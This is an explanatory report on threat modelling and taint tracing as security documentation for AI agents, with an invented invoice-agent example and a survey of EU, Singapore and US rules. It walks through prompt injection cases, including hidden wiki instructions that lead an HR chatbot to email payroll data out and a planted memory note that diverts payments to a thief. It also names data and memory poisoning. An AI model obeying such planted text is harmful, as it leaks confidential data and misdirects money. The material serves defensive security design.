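# Threat Modelling and Taint Tracing as Security Documentation for AI Systems

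## What a threat model and a taint trace record

A threat model records a system's parts, how someone could attack each part, how the designers chose to respond and what risk remains. In taint tracing, also called taint analysis or taint tracking, an analyst or a program marks data as untrusted or confidential where it enters a system and follows it to everything it can affect. The written result is a taint trace. Both methods are decades older than today's AI systems, and they developed separately, threat modelling in design reviews and taint tracing in research on operating systems and programming languages.

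AI agents have brought threat modelling and taint tracing together. An agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next. It reads text from strangers and has access to company systems, so a reviewer needs to know who might attack it and which parts of it hostile text could reach. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency recommends using both methods for agents, and European law requires security documentation that both can contribute to.

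A provider keeps the threat model and the taint trace in a dossier, an organised set of security records that it shows to a reviewer or an authority. The dossier may also hold an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the datasets, models, code and services that make up the system. A traceability chain links a legal requirement to a threat, the threat to a control, and the control to its evidence and owner. In a conformity assessment, the provider or an outside body determines whether a product meets the legal requirements.

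### How an agent works, and how text can hijack it

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot send an email or pay a bill on its own. Developers add that ability through tools, which are external functions whose names and parameters they describe in the model's input. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting loop. The application, an ordinary program around the model, passes the model the conversation so far. The model outputs either a reply in prose or a structured request to call a tool with particular arguments. If it requests a tool, the application runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and passes the whole conversation back. This repeats until the model produces a final reply. Because the application runs the tools, it can perform a security check after the model requests a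 tool and before running it.

The model's context is the text it receives on each pass. It contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's task, the model's own earlier outputs and the results of tool calls. Many agents also have a memory, a store that they write to in one session and read from in another.

The weakness arises when the application assembles the context by joining all messages into a single string, each with a marker for its role (system, user, assistant or tool). The developer's rules and a stranger's email then reach the model as one sequence of text, and no mechanism in the model reliably stops it from treating a sentence in the email as an order. A prompt injection attack exploits this by placing instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them. Security researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection when the text comes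 from a document, website or message that the agent fetches, rather than from the user.

*Securing Agentic AI*, a 2025 discussion paper from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an attack on a company's HR chatbot that answers questions from the internal wiki. An attacker edits the wiki page on setting up a laptop and adds hidden instructions to export last month's payroll file and email it to a certain address when someone asks about payroll. Later an employee asks how to check a payslip from a laptop. The chatbot retrieves the page and emails the payroll file out of the company, without the attacker ever having to talk to it. The firewall does not react, because the chatbot uses a legitimate email tool with valid credentials.

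Developers train models to resist such instructions and put filters around them, but Costa and colleagues point out that these defences are mostly probabilistic, so they may catch an attack but can't be relied on to do so. *Securing Agentic AI* states that no current measure guarantees the robustness of the model itself, and advises organisations to assume that someone else can take control of an agent that reads untrusted data. On that assumption, a reviewer will want the documentation to show what a hijacked model could reach, not just that the model usually refuses bad instructions.

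### The threat model

In *Publish Your Threat Models!*, Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) call the threat model document "the primary engineering record of the security analysis" of a design. They accept various forms, including an analysis paper, an operations guide or the rules of a bug bounty programme, as long as the document answers four questions. Shostack, a security consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, refined these questions between 2006 and 2014.

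The first question is "What are we working on?" Teams often answer with a data-flow diagram, which shows the system's processes, its data stores, the outside parties and the data passing between them. A trust boundary is a line in that diagram where data passes between parts that the designers trust to different degrees, such as a public mailbox and an accounting system. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, defends the question's exact wording, arguing that people who instead ask "What are we building?" drift into re-analysing everything that already exists.

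The team next asks "What can go wrong?" Shostack phrased the question plainly so that engineers would not spend the meeting debating what counts as a threat. For each answer, the team asks "What are we going to do about it?" It can reduce the risk with a control, eliminate it by redesign, transfer it to someone else or accept it. A named person accepts the residual risk, which is whatever remains after the controls. The team should also record decisions not to do something. In Shostack's example, a team decides against collecting identity-card pictures at sign-up because securing them would cost more than they are worth.

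The last question, "Did we do a good job?", started as a mechanical check that a diagram existed and that the team had found some threats. It now also covers whether anyone fixed the problems and whether the effort was worthwhile.

Much of this is information a reviewer could not recover from the code. Kohnfelder and Shostack note that the source does not contain operating procedures and policies, and that a threat model can state which threats the designers did not address, such as attacks by the product's own administrators.

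The method has a fairly exact birthday. On 1 April 1999 Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, told Microsoft's product teams to look for six kinds of threat while a product was still in design. The initials spell STRIDE:

- spoofing, or posing as another user;
- tampering with data;
- repudiation, where someone denies an action and nobody can prove otherwise;
- information disclosure;
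- denial of service;
- elevation of privilege, or gaining rights one should not have.

Kohnfelder and Garg also distinguished three terms that people still confuse. A threat is a potential occurrence, malicious or not, with an undesirable effect. A vulnerability is the characteristic that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit it. For the HR chatbot, the threat is that payroll data leaves the company. The vulnerability is that a bot with an outgoing email tool follows instructions on pages that others can edit, and the attack is editing a page to make the bot send the data. Under elevation of privilege, the memo lists running untrusted data as native code in a trusted process. Prompt injection is similar, except that the untrusted data is written in English.

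The memo appeared in an internal journal and, according to Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE*, was not made public for more than a decade. Its method became routine inside Microsoft. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes a procedure for non-experts that goes through a data-flow diagram element by element and applies the STRIDE categories to each.

### The taint trace

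A trace needs four things. A source is a point where data enters the system, such as an incoming email. A sink is a point where data can do harm or leave the system, such as a payment request. A label records whether the data is trusted (its integrity) and who may see it (its confidentiality). A propagation rule determines an output's label from the labels of its inputs, which is necessary because data usually changes form before it reaches a sink.

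The rule goes back to Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Dorothy Denning, then at Purdue University, objected that most access controls governed who could open a file and took no account of where the contents went afterwards. Her model gives every object a security class. Suppose object *a* has class *A* and object *b* has class *B*. Any value computed from both then has the class *A* ⊕ *B*, whatever the computation was. A second relation, written →, states which flows the policy permits, so a program may store the result in an object of class *C* only if

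*A* ⊕ *B* → *C*.

The smallest version has two classes, confidential and unconfidential. Combining anything with confidential data gives confidential data, and the only requirement is that confidential data never flows into an unconfidential object. The "lattice" of the title is an ordering in which any two classes have a least upper bound, meaning a lowest class that may receive data from both; ⊕ gives that class. Denning also showed that if every operation respects the permitted flows, any sequence of operations does too, so an analyst can check a long path one step at a time.

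Costa and colleagues apply this to agents. Their confidentiality label can be a list of permitted readers. If Ann, Ben and Cleo may read one document and Ben, Cleo and Dan another, only Ben and Cleo may read a text that draws on both. The integrity label lists everyone who could have written to the data, and combining two texts merges their lists. Nobody can say precisely which parts of the context shaped which words of a language model's output, so Costa and colleagues give the output the combined label of everything the model received. This is safe but imprecise, because a single untrusted email in the context makes each later output untrusted.

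Denning also saw that a program can reveal information about a value without copying it. If *b* starts at a nonzero value and the program runs "if *a* = 0 then *b* := 0", anyone who reads *b* afterwards learns whether *a* was zero, even if the assignment never ran. She called this an implicit flow, as opposed to the explicit flow of copying a value. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, which she published with Peter Denning in 1977, describes how a compiler can check a program's flows before the program runs.

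Working programmers met the idea in Perl, a scripting language that many early websites used. In *suidperl & taintperl*, O'Neill (1990) asked on Usenet what taintperl was. Perl's creator, Larry Wall, replied that it was "normal perl plus the taint checks", and that ordinary Perl left the checks out only because they added a little overhead. The checks later became a mode of the language. According to Perl's security manual, command-line arguments, environment variables and all file input count as tainted, and one tainted value taints the whole expression that contains it. With a few exceptions, the program stops with an error if tainted data reaches a command that starts a shell or changes files.

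Programs sometimes have good reason to use outside data. In Perl, the main way to clear the taint is to match the data against a pattern and keep the part that matched. This is an early form of endorsement, a justified decision to treat untrusted data as trusted after a stated check. (The counterpart for secrets is declassification, a justified decision to release confidential data to a wider audience.) But a person has to supply the justification, because Perl does not examine the pattern. A pattern that lets everything through clears the taint just as well as one that permits only letters, digits and a few harmless symbols.

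Perl's designers also left gaps on purpose. If a program uses a tainted value to choose between two fixed strings, the result is untainted, so Perl doesn't record Denning's implicit flow. A clean trace also covers only the sinks someone has listed, and Perl doesn't check what a script prints. SEI, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that this matters for web scripts, where hostile text reaches a visitor's browser through printed output.

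### The invoice agent

The invoice agent is an invented example, set in the accounts department of an invented company. A clerk types an instruction, such as to pay the invoices that arrived this week. The agent reads the suppliers' emails, opens the attached invoices and compares them with the supplier register, which holds the suppliers' bank details. It then sends a request to the company's own payment service. It can also write emails and leave notes in its memory for later sessions.

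| Code | Point in the system | Kind | Label of the data, or possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | The clerk's instruction | Source | Trusted |
| S2 | Supplier emails | Source | Untrusted |
| S3 | Attached invoices | Source | Untrusted |
| S4 | The supplier register | Source | Trusted, confidential |
| K1 | Request to the company's own payment service | Sink | Money goes to the wrong account |
| K2 | Outgoing email | Sink | Confidential data leaves the company |
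| K3 | Internal memory note | Sink | A planted statement survives into later sessions |

The label "untrusted" means only that someone outside the company could have written the text, not that the text is false. Most supplier emails are honest. K3 counts as a sink, even though nothing leaves the company there, because the agent will later read the note back after the email that prompted it has left the context.

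### What each record misses alone

Suppose the accounts team writes a threat list but no trace. The list includes an outsider forging a supplier's email, so the team has the mail server verify senders. It also includes an outsider calling the payment service directly, so the team restricts the service to requests from the agent. Both controls work. Then a thief takes over a real supplier's mailbox and sends an invoice that announces a new bank account. The agent saves the new account details as a memory note. A week later, the clerk asks for the outstanding payments, and the agent reads the note and puts the thief's account number in the payment request.

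Each part passed its test on the list. The problem was the path from S3 to K3 and then, in another session, to K1. A careful team might have thought of it, but a part-by-part list does not require anyone to look for such paths. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* conceded this limit in its own method: nobody could yet show that components that each resist a threat still resist it once combined into a system, and threats often appear only then.

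A trace would have shown that path. It would also show that data from the register (S4) can reach outgoing email (K2), but not whether that matters. The agent uses this path when it writes to a supplier to confirm that supplier's own account number, which the clerk wants it to do, but an email sending every supplier's bank details to a stranger would use the same path. The trace doesn't record who would want to send the second email, what access they would need or how much the company would lose. Kohnfelder and Shostack illustrate the general point by comparing a leaked transaction number, which may be meaningless to whoever finds it, with a leaked social security number, which can lead to identity fraud.

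Some threats involve no tainted path. A clerk may order a payment and later deny it, which is repudiation, or someone may send so many invoices that the agent stalls. Denning did not claim that her model covered all of a system's security requirements, and she wrote that a practical system needs access control as well as flow control. Costa and colleagues note that language models make mistakes even when all the data is trusted. If the invoice agent misreads the clerk's instruction and pays a bill twice, all the data on the way to the payment service may be labelled "trusted".

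## What laws and standards ask for

The European Union's binding rules require companies to analyse security risks and document how they addressed them, but don't name threat modelling or taint tracing. Singapore's voluntary guidance names both methods. Technical standards are also voluntary, but under European law, authorities must presume that a company following certain standards has met the legal requirements those standards cover.

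### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every EU member state. Its duties that matter most for security records concern high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law requires an outside body to assess, such as a medical device.

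Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops or commissions a system and then sells it or puts it into service under their own name. A company that builds an agent for its own staff can therefore be a provider. The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, because Annex III does not list paying suppliers. That would change if the company also had the agent score the creditworthiness of individual customers. A provider that concludes its system falls under an Annex III heading but poses no significant risk must document that conclusion before release. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, adds that national authorities should be able to request the document.

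Article 9 of the Act requires a risk management system, a documented process that continues for as long as the AI system is in use. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It then estimates those risks under intended use and foreseeable misuse, adopts measures against them and judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. These steps resemble Shostack's four questions but cover different harms. A threat model for a recruitment agent might record that an applicant can hide instructions in a CV, and list the damage as a bad hire. Under Article 9, the provider must also consider the applicants the agent wrongly rejects. A company can reuse an existing threat model here if it adds what each attack would do to the people affected.

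Article 15(5) contains the security requirement itself. High-risk systems must be resilient when unauthorised third parties try to exploit a vulnerability to change a system's use, what it produces or how well it works. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address several attacks specific to AI:

- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data;
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components;
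- adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model err;
- attacks on confidentiality;
- flaws in the model.

Prompt injection isn't on the list, but the general duty seems broad enough to cover it. For example, a supplier may email the invoice agent but doesn't have permission to change where the agent sends money.

Since the model may still obey instructions in hostile text, a provider can't rely on the model alone to show resilience. Article 15(5) gives providers some flexibility because it requires technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". A taint trace can help show that the solutions are appropriate by identifying which actions hostile text could influence and where a control blocks that influence.

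Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must demonstrate compliance and give authorities the information they need to assess it "in a clear and comprehensive form". Annex IV sets out the minimum contents. Its entry on security, point 2(h), reads in full "cybersecurity measures put in place". A provider could read this as requiring only a list of measures, such as encryption, access control and input filtering, but a list without the threats they address would hardly meet Article 11's standard. This is the best legal argument for including a threat model, though the Act does not explicitly require one. The case for a taint trace is weaker. A trace would improve the description Annex IV requires of how the software components feed into each other, but a provider could satisfy the wording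 with an ordinary architecture diagram.

Under the Digital Omnibus, small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger, may give the same information in less detail, using a simplified form that the Commission must create. Notified bodies, which carry out external assessments, must accept the form.

A provider that buys its model or tools from a supplier may not know enough about them to complete either record. Article 25(4) of the Act therefore requires a written agreement in which the supplier specifies the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine.

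The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of an Annex III use, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because of product law. For machinery, the Commission will instead write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery regulation by August 2028.

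Systems already on the market when the duties begin need to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption also covers later copies of an unchanged system, because the relevant date is when the provider first sold or deployed that type and model. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

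### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

It is hard to design a system from words like "resilient" and "appropriate", and EU product law normally leaves the technical detail to standards. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard for a legal requirement. If it accepts the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard for that law. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, authorities must presume that a system that conforms to a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They can rebut this presumption of conformity with evidence.

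Following a harmonised standard is optional, but providers that don't follow one have more to document. Point 7 of Annex IV requires a list of the harmonised standards the provider applied. A provider that applied none must instead describe in detail the solutions it adopted, along with any other standards it used.

prEN 18282, on cybersecurity specifications for AI systems, is the intended standard for Article 15's security requirement. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, is preparing it. The letters "pr" mark it as a draft, so it gives no presumption of conformity. The Digital Omnibus postponed the dates mainly because standards such as this one were late, but it also cites late guidance and member states that were slow to set up their authorities. The new dates do not depend on the standards being ready. If prEN 18282 is still unfinished in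 December 2027, providers will have to justify their own solutions.

ISO/IEC 27090 is international guidance on security threats to AI systems and failures in them. Its committee circulated it as a draft international standard in 2025. Because it is guidance, a company cannot fail to conform to it as it could with a specification. It would give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only if the European standards organisations adopted it and the Commission then published a reference to it. A threat modelling team can still use it as a source of threats to consider.

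### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to software and hardware with or without AI. It binds manufacturers of "products with digital elements" that connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network. The act covers only products placed on the EU market, so it doesn't apply to the invoice agent while the company uses it only in-house. It would apply if the company sold the agent to other firms as installable software. A pure cloud service generally falls outside the act, but remote processing that a product needs to function counts as part of the product. The act also excludes some products that have their own security rules, including medical devices.

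This act requires something much closer to a threat model. Under Article 13, the manufacturer must assess the product's cybersecurity risks and use the results from planning through to maintenance. The assessment must consider the product's intended purpose, foreseeable use, operating environment and the assets to be protected. For each item in a list of security requirements in Annex I, it must also state whether the requirement applies to the product and, if so, how the manufacturer implements it. This creates a written link from a legal requirement to a control, which is a large part of a traceability chain.

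One of those requirements, particularly relevant to agents, is that the manufacturer must protect the integrity of data, commands, programs and configuration against manipulation the user has not authorised. When an email makes the invoice agent put a thief's account number in a payment request, someone has manipulated a command without the clerk's authorisation. A threat list would include this attack, and a taint trace would show each place where outside text can affect a command. The manufacturer needs to know those places before it can explain how the product meets the requirement.

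Article 31 and Annex VII require the technical documentation to contain the risk assessment, a description of the architecture, test reports and the process for handling vulnerabilities. If the manufacturer decides that one of the Annex I requirements doesn't apply, it must justify that in the documentation. The manufacturer must prepare the documentation before the product goes on sale and is expected to update it while it supports the product.

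The act entered into force on 10 December 2024, and its obligation to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents started on 11 September 2026. The duties above apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the first high-risk duties under the AI Act.

### When one file satisfies both acts

A high-risk AI system can also be a product with digital elements. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer of such a product does not have to prove its security twice. The product counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements for product properties, the manufacturer's processes meet those for handling vulnerabilities, and the EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The declaration is the document in which the manufacturer takes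 legal responsibility for compliance.

The third condition limits how much work the shortcut saves. A manufacturer that has considered only ordinary software flaws can't declare that it has reached the level in Article 15, because Article 15 covers data poisoning and adversarial examples. According to Recital 77 of the EU AI Act, the risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act should consider AI-specific vulnerabilities such as these, as well as relevant risks to fundamental rights. Recitals don't impose duties of their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret a law's articles. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a single set of technical documentation for both acts, but the manufacturer still has to do the AI part of the analysis.

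The Digital Omnibus copied the rule into the AI Act as Article 42(3) to make it easier to find. According to the Omnibus's recitals, the relationship between the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act should not change. The rule covers only cybersecurity, so accuracy and robustness, which Article 15 also requires, need their own evidence. Meeting the AI Act does not, in turn, satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act. Makers of AI medical devices can't use the rule, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes their products.

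### Singapore's guidance

An addendum to Singapore's 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems recommends threat modelling and taint tracing together. It shares its main title, *Securing Agentic AI*, with a separate 2025 discussion paper by the Cyber Security Agency and FAR.AI. The agency released a draft of the addendum on 22 October 2025 and, according to CSA Singapore's *CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners* (2025), took comments until the end of December. It published the final version on 17 June 2026.

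The Addendum is written for system owners, meaning the organisations responsible for an agent, and its measures are voluntary. It extends an ordinary risk assessment, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The owner assesses how autonomous the system is, uses threat modelling to find where security risks could occur in its workflows, identifies the risks of each capability, and then chooses controls. Owners who rent an agent as an online service can use the results to ask the vendor specific questions. The Addendum names two main risks of agents, rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data, which in taint tracing are failures of integrity and confidentiality respectively. It does not cover fairness, transparency or AI safety in general, or criminals who use AI to attack others.

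In its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025), the American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG), which represents nearly 650 companies, praised the agency's draft for adding taint tracing and illustrating it with mapped workflows. It then asked how a company should identify tainted flows without building "entirely new, resource-intensive systems", and how much weight to give these controls relative to others. It also asked for help defining trust, since what counts as trusted or critical varies between industries. It suggested that the agency draw on existing data protection guidelines, for example by advising companies to classify their data or use an existing trust framework.

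The security company CrowdStrike (2025) argued that taint tracing, like several other recommendations in the draft, depends on "rich, timely and well-governed telemetry", meaning detailed records of what systems are doing. It asked the agency to recognise unified security data platforms as a way to provide this. CrowdStrike sells such platforms, which is a reason for some caution. Its argument also applies mainly to tracing in a running system. The Addendum's procedure allows an analyst to follow data through a workflow diagram by hand, which requires accurate knowledge of the design but no telemetry. For a small system like the invoice agent, this could take a few days with a spreadsheet. The Chamber's worry about cost is much more serious for a company that wants to detect tainted flows continuously across hundreds of agents.

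Singapore's other relevant document is the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the country's communications and media sectors. The government launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI* describes it as non-binding. The framework covers all the risks of deploying agents, so only part of it is about security.

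IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), now in version 1.5, recommends threat modelling to make risk assessments more rigorous. Threat modelling identifies specific sequences of actions an attacker might take, such as poisoning the agent's memory or misusing its tools, so that the assessor can choose controls to match. The framework advises organisations to update the threat model regularly. It calls taint tracing "often useful" for complex systems, and describes it as a way to see where untrusted data could travel by charting how the parts of a system work together. This description covers integrity but omits the other half of taint tracing, which follows confidential data outwards.

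The rest of the framework partly fills that gap. It lists an agent's access to external systems as a risk factor twice, once because it makes prompt injection more likely and once because the agent can leak data through it. An assessor who applies both entries has to consider the same connection as a source and as a sink. IMDA refers readers to the Addendum for instructions on how to perform the two methods, but the framework was last updated on 5 June 2026, twelve days before the final Addendum appeared, so it refers to the draft.

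### Other standards and laws

EN 304 223, a December 2025 standard from ETSI, the European standards organisation for telecommunications, explicitly names threat modelling. It sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems and grew out of a voluntary British code of practice. Developers and system operators must analyse threats and manage the risks, and their threat modelling should include regular reviews and cover attacks specific to AI. The standard also has a provision for developers to document where their training data came from, which is useful for taint tracing, though the standard doesn't mention that technique. EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard for the AI Act, because the Commission gave that task to CEN and CENELEC, so following it doesn't give a company a presumption of conformity with the Act.

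In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on two voluntary aids. Its Cyber AI Profile, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It is also preparing control overlays, which adapt its existing catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. Federal agencies already have to select controls from that catalogue. It includes a control on threat modelling by developers, and others on labelling information with security attributes and enforcing rules about where it may flow. A US agency can therefore find an official basis there for both threat-modelling and taint-tracing records, although the catalogue doesn't use the term "taint tracing".

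Since March 2023, US law has required companies seeking approval for a connected medical device to submit plans for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. The law doesn't mention threat models, but guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides on approval, recommends submitting one, along with diagrams of the device's architecture and of how data passes through it. The guidance is non-binding, but it carries weight because a company that omits the threat model has to convince the same agency in some other way that the device is secure.

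Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must cover how they protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, from 2028. These laws require developers to explain how they manage severe risks across the company, not to analyse one deployed system. A company that builds an invoice agent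 on another company's frontier model has no duties under them.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Whom it concerns | Record | Names either method? | Dates and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding law** | | | | |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 11 and 15(5) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Risk management records and technical documentation, including cybersecurity measures | Neither | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for AI under product law |
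| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected software and hardware | Cybersecurity risk assessment within the technical documentation | Neither | 11 December 2027; reporting since 11 September 2026 |
| US medical-device statute | Companies seeking approval for connected devices | Vulnerability plans and a list of software components | Neither | Since March 2023 |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework | Neither | Since January 2026 |
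| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework | Neither | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework; independent audits | Neither | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| **Intended harmonised standard** | | | | |
| prEN 18282 | Providers who choose to follow it | Security specifications for AI systems | Text not final | Draft; no presumption of conformity |
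| **Voluntary standards and guidance** | | | | |
| Singapore's Addendum | Owners of agentic systems | Risk assessment with mapped workflows | Both | Final since 17 June 2026 |
| IMDA's governance framework | Organisations deploying agents | Risk assessment | Both | Version 1.5, May 2026 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers and operators of AI | Threat analysis and system documentation | Threat modelling | December 2025 |
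| ISO/IEC 27090 | Any organisation using AI | None; guidance on threats | Describes threats | Draft circulated in 2025 |
| NIST profile and overlays | Any organisation; federal agencies must already use the underlying catalogue | Selected security outcomes and controls | Threat modelling, in the catalogue | Profile in preliminary draft, December 2025; overlays in preparation |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Companies seeking approval for medical devices | Threat model and architecture diagrams | Threat modelling | In use |

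## Building the threat model

Neither EU act prescribes a method for finding threats, so a company can choose its own. The team usually defines the system's boundary, lists the assets and the people who might attack them, and draws a data-flow diagram. It then looks for threats at each element of the diagram, rates them and chooses a response to each threat. Finally, it records the residual risk and who accepts it.

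### Boundary, assets and actors

The system boundary separates the parts the team will analyse from those it only records assumptions about. For the invoice agent, the team includes the application, its memory, the mailbox, the supplier register and the payment service. The payment service belongs inside the boundary even though another department runs it, because otherwise nobody would check which payment requests it accepts. The language model runs on a vendor's servers, so the team leaves it outside and records its assumptions, for example that the vendor deletes the invoices after processing them.

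Ekeh, in *Towards Model-driven Trustworthiness Assessment of AI Systems*, divides an AI system's assets into system assets, such as the model and the infrastructure that trains and runs it, and the business assets they support, such as training data and intellectual property. The invoice agent's main assets are the company's money, the suppliers' bank details and the ability to pay bills on time. Ekeh also compared the documentation of eight language-model systems with a list of security requirements, and every system scored below 40%. Thin documentation may partly explain the low scores, but a team that rents a model should expect to need answers from the vendor.

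The list of actors should include people whose actions are authorised. In *TRACE*, a threat-modelling method from the security firm Oak Security, Beyer (2026) objects that STRIDE omits who the actor is and whether the action was authorised. For the invoice agent, the team lists strangers who can send an email, a thief who controls a real supplier's mailbox, a dishonest supplier, a dishonest employee and the vendor's staff. Beyer also recommends writing down critical invariants, properties that must always hold. For the invoice agent, one invariant is that money goes only to bank accounts an employee has verified.

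### The data-flow diagram

The invoice agent's diagram has three outside parties (the clerk, the suppliers and the model vendor), two processes (the application and the payment service), three data stores (the mailbox, the register and the memory) and eleven data flows.

| From | To | Data | Crosses a trust boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Application | Instruction (S1) | No |
| Application | Clerk | Summaries and questions | No |
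| Suppliers | Mailbox | Emails and invoices (S2, S3) | No, the mailbox is on the untrusted side |
| Mailbox | Application | Emails and invoices (S2, S3) | Yes |
| Supplier register | Application | Bank details (S4) | No |
| Application | Memory | Notes (K3) | Yes |
| Memory | Application | Notes from earlier sessions | Yes |
| Application | Model vendor | The whole context | Yes |
| Model vendor | Application | Replies and tool requests | Yes |
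| Application | Payment service | Payment request (K1) | Yes |
| Application | Suppliers | Outgoing email (K2) | Yes |

The memory is the easiest part to get wrong. It sits on the company's own server, so a team may draw it on the trusted side and never examine what comes out of it. But a saved note can repeat a sentence from a stranger's email, so the team should treat reading a note back as a boundary crossing.

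Microsoft's version of STRIDE lists the categories to consider for each kind of element. Outside parties get spoofing and repudiation, processes get all six categories, and data stores and data flows get tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. For this small diagram, that makes 60 questions. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines a larger, real system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. It has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties, which would make 166 questions by the same rule. Most answers are short, and a team can treat similar flows together, but it should expect to spend longer on the flows that cross a trust boundary.

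### STRIDE on the invoice agent

- Spoofing: a thief writes from a forged address or a hijacked supplier mailbox, or logs in as the clerk.
- Tampering: someone alters a bank account in the register, a note in the memory or an invoice on its way to the agent.
- Repudiation: the clerk denies ordering a payment, or claims that the model chose the account. The application therefore needs to log the instruction, the model's request and the text the model had read, in a place that neither the clerk nor the agent can edit.
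- Information disclosure: the agent emails one supplier's bank details to another. It may also send the vendor register entries that the task didn't require.
- Denial of service: someone sends thousands of invoices, or one with thousands of pages, and uses up the budget for the model. Real suppliers then go unpaid.
- Elevation of privilege: a supplier, who may only send invoices, gets the agent to make a payment request that only the clerk may order.

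Many attacks fit several categories. *Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) lists prompt injection under both tampering and repudiation, and elevation of privilege would also fit. The choice of category matters little as long as the team records the threat and responds to it.

### Threats that STRIDE doesn't readily prompt

Most attacks on AI systems fit a STRIDE category, but the categories help only a team that already knows the attacks exist. Someone who asks how an outsider could tamper with an invoice will think of a changed amount before they think of an added sentence that gives the model instructions. The team should therefore also consider six threats by name.

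Prompt injection is the most urgent threat to the invoice agent, because anyone can send it an email. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants a false statement or an instruction in the agent's memory, as the thief with the new bank account did.

Data poisoning happens before the agent runs, so a diagram of the running system doesn't show it. If the company fine-tunes its model on past invoices, a supplier could send months of invoices that teach the model to approve a certain kind of surcharge. The team needs a second diagram for the training process, or at least a note that this diagram is missing.

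Evasion is the use of adversarial examples, which contain no instructions. A supplier might alter the layout of an invoice so that the agent fails to recognise it as a duplicate. In model extraction, an attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to build a copy of the model. With a rented model this is mainly the vendor's problem, but it becomes the company's problem if the company's own version was trained on confidential payment records.

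Unsafe autonomous action can happen without an attacker. The agent may pay a bill twice by mistake, or decide that the quickest way to settle a query is to email every supplier. The threat model should include such mistakes as well as attacks.

### Threat catalogues

Three public catalogues help a team that doesn't yet know which attacks to expect. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's equivalent for ordinary IT systems. ATLAS is most useful for turning a vague entry such as "someone manipulates the agent" into a sequence of steps that the people monitoring the system can look for. Beyer points out that ATT&CK describes how known attackers behave, not what a particular system has to protect, and the same is true of ATLAS.

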